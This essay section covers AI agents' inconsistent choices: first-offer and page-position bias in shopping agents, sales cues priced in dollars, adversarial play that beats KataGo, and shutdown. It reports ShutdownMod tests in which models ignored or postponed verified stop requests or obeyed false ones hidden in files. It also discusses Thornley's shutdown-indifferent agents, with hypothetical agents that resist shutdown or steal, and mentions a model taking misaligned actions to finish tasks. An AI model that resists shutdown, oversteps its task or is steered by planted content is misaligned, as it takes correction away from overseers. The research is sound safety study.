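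The agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it in every trial of some conditions. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but it still took the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first usually gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business in this market could therefore gain more by answering faster than by improving its food or cutting its prices.

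Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents were satisficing, like the traveller who booked the first acceptable hotel room. But here, comparing more offers takes very little effort. Suppose three suitable restaurants each set a price at random between $8 and $12. The first offer averages $10, and the cheapest of the three averages $9. The agent should therefore wait for all three unless waiting and reading two more short messages uses up a dollar's worth of time and computation, which is unlikely. If sellers learned that the agent never compared offers, the fastest one could also charge as much as the agent would accept.

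The choice rates don't show how much customers lost, because a customer loses nothing when the agent takes the first of three equally good offers. Another result suggests that the losses can be large. When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose poor offers sometimes arrived first. The models may also have handled the longer lists poorly.

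Training can stop an AI seller from bargaining only with the highest opening bidder. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller with three possible buyers, who opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the seller bargained only with the buyer who bid $10.50. That buyer could pay up to $25.40, while one of the others could have paid $40.11. After reinforcement learning, the seller quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three before choosing one. This is only one negotiation, but it suggests that the bias comes from how developers train models rather than from a shortage of computation.

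The party that makes the first offer can also gain from anchoring. In the simulated bargaining over a camera in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the final price was generally higher when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and it was lowest on average when the buyer made the first offer.

### The best place on the page

A seller may also gain from a product's position on the page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) put eight products from Amazon on a mock shopping page, in two rows of four, and asked models to choose one. They randomized the positions, varied the prices, ratings and labels, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice.

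The figures in the table follow from their estimates. The choice rates are calculated as if all eight products were identical, so a model with no position bias would choose each one 12.5 percent of the time. The last column shows how much a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could raise its price without losing sales.

| Model | Best position | Worst position | Price rise offset by the top row |
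|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% | About 110% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% | About 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% | 17% |

Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The bias also remained when the models received a plain text list instead of an image of the page. In that format, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Order effects this strong make it hard to tell what a model prefers, so *PriceBench* (2026), a test of AI booking agents, treats a check for first-offer bias as necessary for measuring a model's preferences.

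The differences in which positions the models favour look like accidents of training. Each model favours a different column, and the bias of Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced a preview version with the official release. Favouring the top row could be a reasonable shortcut on a real shopping site if the site puts its best products there, but that wouldn't explain these differences. Favouring one position also didn't reduce how much the models had to read, because they had already processed the whole page.

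Failing to notice small discounts looks more like a sensible way to save effort. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1 percent cheaper, GPT-4o missed it more than a quarter of the time, but it made far fewer mistakes when the discount was 10 percent. Missing a 1 percent discount on a $100 purchase costs the customer only $1. Rational inattention predicts fewer errors when errors cost more, but any imprecise comparison of prices would produce the same pattern.

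Sellers can also rewrite their descriptions to suit the model. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI the page and the sales figures, and asked it to improve one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopper, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised the share of a phone cover by 23.6 points. Some of the gains may have come from clearer descriptions, which would help customers as well.

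### What a sales cue is worth

Choice rates are a poor measure of a seller's power once they reach 100 percent. If a model always picks the product with the sales pitch, the rate can't show whether the pitch would still work at a price $1 higher or $30 higher. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solved this problem by measuring each cue in money:

1. Take two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and add one sentence to the description of one of them.
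2. Ask the model which product it would recommend, and require a one-word answer.
3. Repeat the question 24 times. Put the sentence on each product equally often, and show the product that has it first in half of the trials, so that order effects cancel out.
4. Raise the price of the product with the sentence in steps, up to 26 percent, and repeat the test at each price.
5. Find the price at which the model chooses that product only half the time. The percentage increase is the cue's price-equivalent.

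The full study ran 113,472 trials with seven models, using headphones and coffee machines. When headphones were priced equally, GPT-4o chose the product with the cue at least 95 percent of the time in six conditions. The price-equivalents of those six cues ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results and what they would mean for headphones that normally cost $130.

| Sentence | Price-equivalent | On a $130 pair |
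|---|---|---|
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | $28 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | $26 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | $17 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | $2 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it," against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | $29 |
| A percentage, against the same number as a fraction | 0% | $0 |

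Suppose 1,000 customers ask GPT-4o to choose between two equally good pairs of headphones at $130. Without any cue, each seller makes about 500 sales. If one seller adds the sentence about 10,000 customers and raises its price by 12.9 percent, to $146.77, it still makes about 500 sales and takes in $8,385 more. The 12.9 percent figure is an average, and the price increase that the sentence offset ranged from 10 percent for one pair of products to more than 26 percent for another.

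The extra $16.77 may not be wasted. If 10,000 people really chose these headphones, that is some evidence that they are good, and a careful human shopper might pay more for them too. GPT-4o also seemed to treat recommendations as evidence. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8 percent on headphones but only 1.9 percent on a coffee machine, where audio experts have no special knowledge. But a seller can write such claims even if they're false, and the model had no way to check them.

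The sentences about keeping and returning headphones convey the same fact, so a customer has no reason to pay $29 more for one wording. This is a decision inconsistency, like the one with survival and death rates. But some changes of wording had no effect on GPT-4o, such as replacing a percentage with a fraction or putting a rating on a different scale.

Saving computation doesn't explain the framing effect well. The effect's price-equivalent was 7.6 percent for Claude Sonnet, 1.6 percent for GPT-4o mini and zero for Llama 3.3 70B. All of these models answered in one word, so the ones that resisted the framing didn't do so by writing out more reasoning. Training is the more likely cause. When one of two identical products was priced 10 percent higher, Amazon's Nova Micro still chose it 44 percent of the time, so its high price-equivalents mainly reflect a low sensitivity to price.

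Buecheler and colleagues used the same method to estimate how much being listed first was worth. For the models that responded well to price, it was worth at most 3.2 percent of the price. Allouah and colleagues' estimates imply a far larger effect for two models, equivalent to a doubling of price. The difference may arise because comparing two identical products is much easier than choosing among eight different ones. Position may matter most when a model has no simple way to choose.

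Similar influence can also work outside a mock shop, on shopping assistants that the public uses. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which specially written web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors'. As more sellers used this method, the assistants recommended all of those sellers' products less often. The research doesn't show how much money anyone has made from such attacks.

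### A simulation of platforms and sellers learning together

The company that runs a shopping site controls the order of the products, and sellers control the descriptions. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, used a simulated market to study what might happen if both learned by trial and error how to earn more from an AI shopper. The shopper was a formula rather than a language model. It scored products on quality and price but also favoured those near the top, those with badges and those with manipulative descriptions.

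Customers' average gain, measured as quality minus price, fell by 37 percent when both the platform and the sellers learned, and by 27 percent when only the platform learned. When only the sellers learned, it rose by about 10 percent, because better sellers earned more per sale and could afford more persuasive descriptions. Position bias caused most of the harm. The loss was still 29 percent when Affonso removed the shopper's other biases. In a further test, the sellers' manipulation harmed customers only when the platform ranked products entirely by how much sellers paid.

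These percentages depend on how strong the shopper's biases are. Affonso based those biases partly on Allouah and colleagues' results and made position count far more than differences in quality and price. A shopper that valued the first position at 3 percent of the price would give the platform much less to exploit. The shopper's biases also never changed, whereas a real developer could retrain a model that kept making bad purchases.

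### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a search through possible continuations with a neural network that learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo.

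The adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. It learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often didn't detect the danger until one move before the capture.

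The adversary won 97 percent of games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, which made it much stronger than the best human players. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. These results form a cycle, but no player has cyclic preferences. KataGo always tries to win and has no conflicting goals for a trader to exploit, but it misjudges one kind of position, which an opponent can create on purpose.

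People can use the trick too. One of Wang's colleagues, an expert Go player, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, without a computer's help. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

### What more search and training achieved

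KataGo's developer began adding examples of the trick to its training in December 2022. The original adversary then rarely won, so Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions and two other defences. One defence alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The first three rows of the table show how often the original adversary won, and the remaining rows show how often newly trained adversaries won. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by the organization FAR.AI.

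| Go program | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| | 1 million | 82% |
| | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

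More search was a very inefficient defence for the 2022 version of KataGo. Examining about 2,400 times as many positions lowered the adversary's win rate only from 97 to 72 percent, and a single move could then take more than an hour on a good home computer. Search worked better after KataGo had trained on examples of the trick. The rows for later versions don't show a steady trend, partly because each adversary had a different amount of training.

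Training KataGo against a known attack took relatively little computation, but it didn't prepare KataGo for variations. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries more than 90 percent of the time at most search settings. But the last adversary won 42 percent of games, though its training took about a quarter as much computation as KataGo's. Most of the successful attacks again involved a ring of stones, with small changes that a person could easily handle.

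*ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that combines KataGo's usual design with a transformer. The network greatly reduced the original attack's success rate, which had averaged 70 percent, but Tseng and colleagues note that it still misjudged some ring positions. KataGo has since released its own transformer network. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that this network is significantly stronger and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. However, strength in ordinary games does not reliably predict resistance to attacks, since every program in the table was also very strong.

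The Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, was still talking about the weakness in August 2026. He said that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his claim, which isn't a measured win rate against a current program. But the Korean champion Shin Jin-seo used ordinary play when he beat KataGo in a match game that July. He started with a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

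The blind spot probably comes from training by self-play. A program that mostly plays itself may rarely face an opponent who builds these rings deliberately, so it has little chance to learn to evaluate them correctly. The mistake loses almost no games against ordinary opponents, so a program chosen for its average results could easily contain it. But it doesn't look like an optimal way to save computation, because people can teach a novice to avoid the trap, while KataGo falls into it even after examining millions of positions.

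Players outside the research team have used the trick to beat several leading Go programs, and some found new versions of it that KataGo's developer added to the program's training. A seller whose product an AI shopper overvalues could make money on every sale, and so would have more reason to keep the method secret than these players, who only won games.

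## Do lasting inconsistencies make AI systems safer or more dangerous?

Most lasting inconsistencies probably make AI systems more dangerous. They give other people a way to steer a system, and they make tests a worse guide to how it will behave in use. They offer little protection, since a system that chooses inconsistently between small things can still be very good at achieving something harmful. The main exception may be an inconsistency that designers create on purpose by training an agent to have no preference about when people shut it down.

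### One weakness, many copies

Whoever arranges an AI agent's options can influence what it chooses, as sellers did in the shopping experiments. This would matter more if the agent were screening job applicants or choosing suppliers, where a bad choice is harder to spot than an overpriced pair of headphones.

A seller who finds a sentence that sways one copy of a model can use it on every customer whose agent runs on that model. Copies are also poor at checking each other. If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of bad deals and their mistakes are independent, only 1 bad deal in 1,000 gets past all three. If the reviewers are copies that always miss the same deals, 1 in 10 does. Real copies would fall between these rates, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

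A different model is a better check than a copy of the same one, because it may not share the weakness. The sentence about nine out of ten buyers keeping their headphones swayed GPT-4o but had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. One advantage of copies over human shoppers is that a developer can correct a weakness in all of them at once. KataGo's developer corrected a weakness in the Go program this way, but new adversaries then beat it with variations on the original attack.

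### The same model in a different setting

A developer may test a model at one reasoning budget while its users run it at another. Users may not know which budget they are getting. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model.

The evidence that budgets change how safely a model behaves is limited and mixed. In a preliminary experiment of about 420 trials, *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested whether an instruction to pursue profit made five models more permissive. The effect on o4-mini was about 20 percentage points at low and default effort but only 3 points at high effort. The three models that had resisted the instruction in an earlier test resisted it at every effort level.

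*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found the opposite pattern. As models reasoned for longer, they became more accurate on ordinary questions, but their safety scores fell when somebody was trying to mislead them. The safety experiment artificially triggered longer reasoning in models that don't normally do it, so the results may not apply to a model with an effort setting. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), two small models also became less safe after training on examples of reasoning, mainly in answers where they reasoned at length. In 67 percent of the harmful answers with long reasoning, the model mentioned a safety or ethical concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway.

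The effort setting is an unreliable measure of how much a model thinks, as it was in Kraishan's experiment. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the setting changed the number of tokens only modestly and seemed to act as an upper limit. Developers would therefore need to test every setting they offer and record how much the model reasoned.

There is better evidence that behaviour depends on other features of the setting. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of software work and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, models refused, postponed or ignored between 0.8 and 3.6 percent of the requests, depending on the type of task. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 0.9 percent of the time on one set of programming tasks and 11.7 percent on another.

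The table shows results from the second set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2. The last column comes from a separate test with 32 false requests per model, each hidden in a file or query result that the model read while working.

| Model | Didn't stop, could check the request | Didn't stop, couldn't check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
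| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

In the first column of figures, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look almost equally obedient. When they couldn't check whether a request was genuine, Fable 5 ignored many more genuine requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed many more false ones. These differences aren't necessarily decision inconsistencies, since a model has some reason to distrust a request it can't verify. But they show that a model's results in one setting can be a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

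### Accidents and wrong goals

A common fear is that a very capable AI system will steadily pursue a wrong goal over a long time. Some argue that inconsistency makes AI safer because a system that keeps undermining its own plans is less able to do this. Hägele and colleagues interpret their results on random error this way. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown.

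Random failures tend to show up in testing, which is one advantage for safety. If a model deletes the wrong file once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 100,000 similar tasks should reveal about ten cases. A system with a hidden goal, by contrast, might behave well throughout the test. But random failures can still be frequent and serious. If the file-deleting model handled ten million tasks a day, it would delete the wrong file about 1,000 times daily.

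A model with high error-incoherence can still have a large bias, because the measure rises whenever variance grows and bias stays the same. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure bias and variance only where there is a well-defined target, which limits what their method can reveal about hidden goals. They also say that steady pursuit of a badly chosen training goal remains a problem. They think their results make it relatively more important to study reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

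The main reply to the argument is that harmful plans rarely depend on perfect consistency. A thief whose choice of getaway car depends on which one is mentioned first can still rob a bank. KataGo has a weakness that amateurs can exploit, but it beats almost everyone who plays normally. People have all the inconsistencies described so far and still build power stations and fight wars.

Random error is a bigger obstacle to long plans, but an agent that checks its work can overcome much of it. If each of 100 steps has a 1 percent chance of failing and one failure ruins the plan, the plan succeeds 37 percent of the time. If the agent notices each failure and can retry that step once, the plan succeeds 99 percent of the time. Checking and retrying also make an agent more useful for ordinary work, so developers have a strong reason to train agents to do both.

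Current models can also cause harm by pursuing one task too hard for an hour, whether or not their preferences are consistent from one day to the next. Such harm is neither an accident nor part of a long-term plot. In an April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but that it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Biyani and colleagues saw a mild version of this in Kimi K3, which hurried to finish when ordered to stop because its token budget was nearly used up.

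### Incomplete preferences and the off switch

Some inconsistency may be worth building into AI systems. Elliott Thornley, who disputed the coherence arguments, wants agents that shut down when told to, don't try to prevent or cause that order, and otherwise do their work well. An agent with complete preferences will usually prefer either to keep running or to stop, and may then use resources to secure that outcome. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer making three paperclips in an hour to making two in an hour, but have no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run.

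This lack of preference must be a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a single paperclip to the longer run would make it prefer that run.

In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips learns that people want to shut it down. Resisting would use resources worth one paperclip but would probably let it run longer.

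| | If it runs for one step | If it runs for two steps | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized its average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown is better whether it runs for one step or two, so it allows shutdown. It doesn't count the higher chance of a longer run as a benefit of resisting. Thornley compares this to getting a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. Somebody with no preference between the flavours wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

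The argument works only if resisting shutdown uses up something the agent values, and Thornley expects that it will in almost every case. One exception is an agent that builds its factory on top of the off switch because that is the most convenient site. Having several switches would make such an accident less serious.

### Would the gaps survive?

The earlier dispute over completeness suggests that such an agent can keep traders from exploiting it if it remembers what it has turned down. Thornley adds that a competent agent in the real world will never be certain how long it will run, so each of its options will carry some chance of every possible run length. Under Thornley's full set of conditions, the agent's preferences between such options are complete, so the money pump that exploits preference gaps doesn't apply.

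But the agent still violates independence. Suppose a coin toss decides what happens next. On heads, the agent will run for two steps and make one paperclip. On tails, it can allow shutdown or resist:

- If it allows shutdown, it has an 80 percent chance of running for one step and making 1 paperclip, and a 20 percent chance of running for two and making 6.
- If it resists, it has a 20 percent chance of running for one step and making 1 paperclip, and an 80 percent chance of running for two and making 5.

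After tails, the agent allows shutdown, because 6 is better than 5 and the one-step results are equal. Before the toss, it averages over every way it might run for two steps, including heads. In those cases, planning to allow shutdown gives an average of 1.8 paperclips and planning to resist gives 2.8, so the agent would like to commit in advance to resisting. A trader could charge it to make that commitment and charge it again after tails to undo it, much like the trader with the switch in the Allais example.

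Thornley accepts that this is a weakness, and that the threat of such pumps might lead an agent to change its own preferences. Thornley replies that an agent would need resources to bind or rewrite itself, and would choose the way that used the fewest, which people would probably notice. This is plausible for a system that people watch closely, but less reassuring for one that can easily write and run other programs.

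Another worry is that the agent will come to act as if its preferences were complete. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems on how agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid dominated strategies. In the discussion beneath it, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth objected that such an agent might settle on a plan at the start and protect it by making sure that somebody pressed the off switch, or that nobody did. Petersen answered that an agent that picks one option today might pick another from the same list tomorrow, which an agent with a fixed preference between them wouldn't do. Petersen also agreed that gaps alone don't make an agent safe to shut down, and that Thornley's other conditions are needed. The coin toss shows that Wentworth's worry has some basis when an agent can bind itself to a plan.

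### What the proposal would give up

An agent that ignores its effect on its own shutdown can be reckless. Thornley describes one that can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running afterwards, it will earn another $100. Stealing makes shutdown 99 percent likely, compared with 1 percent for honest work, so honest work earns about $100 on average and stealing earns $3. The agent still steals, because stealing earns $1 more for any given run length. Thornley answers that people can then shut it down and train it not to steal, but this works only if they can recover from its first mistake.

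Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this loss of performance can be arbitrarily large. If an agent can collect one coin in a short run or a thousand in a longer one, training it to choose each length half the time loses almost 500 coins per run on average. Thorstad also gives two reasons to doubt that people need to accept the loss. An agent that cares at all about what people want should treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing would be harmful. In addition, the existing experiments don't involve catastrophes.

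*ShutdownMod*, published four months later, supports some of Thorstad's doubts. When models could check who had sent a request, most of them almost always stopped. But in recordings of real developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures to stop came after the check had confirmed the request. Those failures made up about 0.9 percent of all the tests in those sessions. In some of them, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, so the 0.9 percent may overstate deliberate resistance.

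Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether training can produce the gaps. The method has three parts:

1. The model faces the same task 32 times and chooses between a shorter and a longer run each time.
2. It earns less reward each time it repeats a length it has already chosen often.
3. Its reward also depends on how well it does compared with the best possible result for that length.

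After this training, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B chose each length about half the time and nearly always did the best work available for that length. Cullen and colleagues also gave them new problems like the one with paperclips, where they could accept worse results at every length in return for a longer expected run. The average probability of doing so fell from 62 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent for Llama, but Thornley's theory requires it to be zero. Llama also became reluctant to extend its run even when that would have improved the result at every length. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the experiment is only early evidence about agents that could resist shutdown.

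Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, suggest giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority. This violates the continuity axiom, because no amount of useful work could make up for disobeying, but nobody has found a money pump that exploits violations of continuity. However, an agent that took this priority literally could spend all its effort checking that it hadn't missed an instruction. Benavoli and colleagues also argue for incomplete preferences, because people choosing between options they can't compare may answer differently each time, and an AI that mistakes this for irrationality has less reason to defer to them.

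### Remedies and what they cost

Developers can make an agent harder to steer without removing every inconsistency. The table compares five remedies, using the experiments in earlier sections.

| Remedy | Evidence | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize the order of options | Strong for position bias | Almost none to shuffle once, double to ask in both orders |
| Check related answers against one another | Good at finding conflicts, poor at improving accuracy | At least one more question per check |
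| Average several attempts | Strong for random error, none for a bias that all attempts share | 32 times as much for 32 attempts |
| Restate irrelevant numbers | Weak: anchoring fell by about a tenth, which could be chance | A few tokens |
| Raise the reasoning budget | Mixed: helped with some framing and values, but not with anchoring | 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens in two examples |

Shuffling the offers gives the most protection for the effort. If software collects all the offers and shuffles them before showing them to the model, a seller gains nothing on average by answering first or paying for the top row. The model may still choose partly by position, so the customer may still get a poor product. The software can check for this by asking the model again with the order reversed. If the choice changes, the software can ask a person or compare the products in another way.

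Checking whether related answers agree is also more useful for detecting errors than for fixing them, since making forecasts agree didn't make them more accurate. Checking every pair soon becomes impractical, since 100 answers form 4,950 pairs. It makes more sense to check the few answers that an action depends on, such as the values an agent puts on two flights before it books one.

Averaging several attempts, or taking a majority vote, is useful before a single step that an agent can't undo, such as a large payment. It is more useful if the attempts vary in order and wording or include a different model. Restating numbers takes little computation, so it may be worth doing, but it isn't a reliable defense against a seller who chooses the anchor.

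A larger reasoning budget is easiest to justify when the stakes are high. If a misleading sentence makes a customer overpay by $17 and extra reasoning costs one cent, the reasoning is worthwhile if it prevents the mistake more than once in 1,700 purchases. We don't know whether it would, because the experiment that measured the dollar effect of such sentences required one-word answers. The presence of an adversary strengthens the case for more reasoning, but extra reasoning is a poor defence against a blind spot. KataGo remained vulnerable even when it searched millions of positions. The software around the model should set the reasoning budget, because models tested on mathematics exams barely changed their effort when a question was worth more points.
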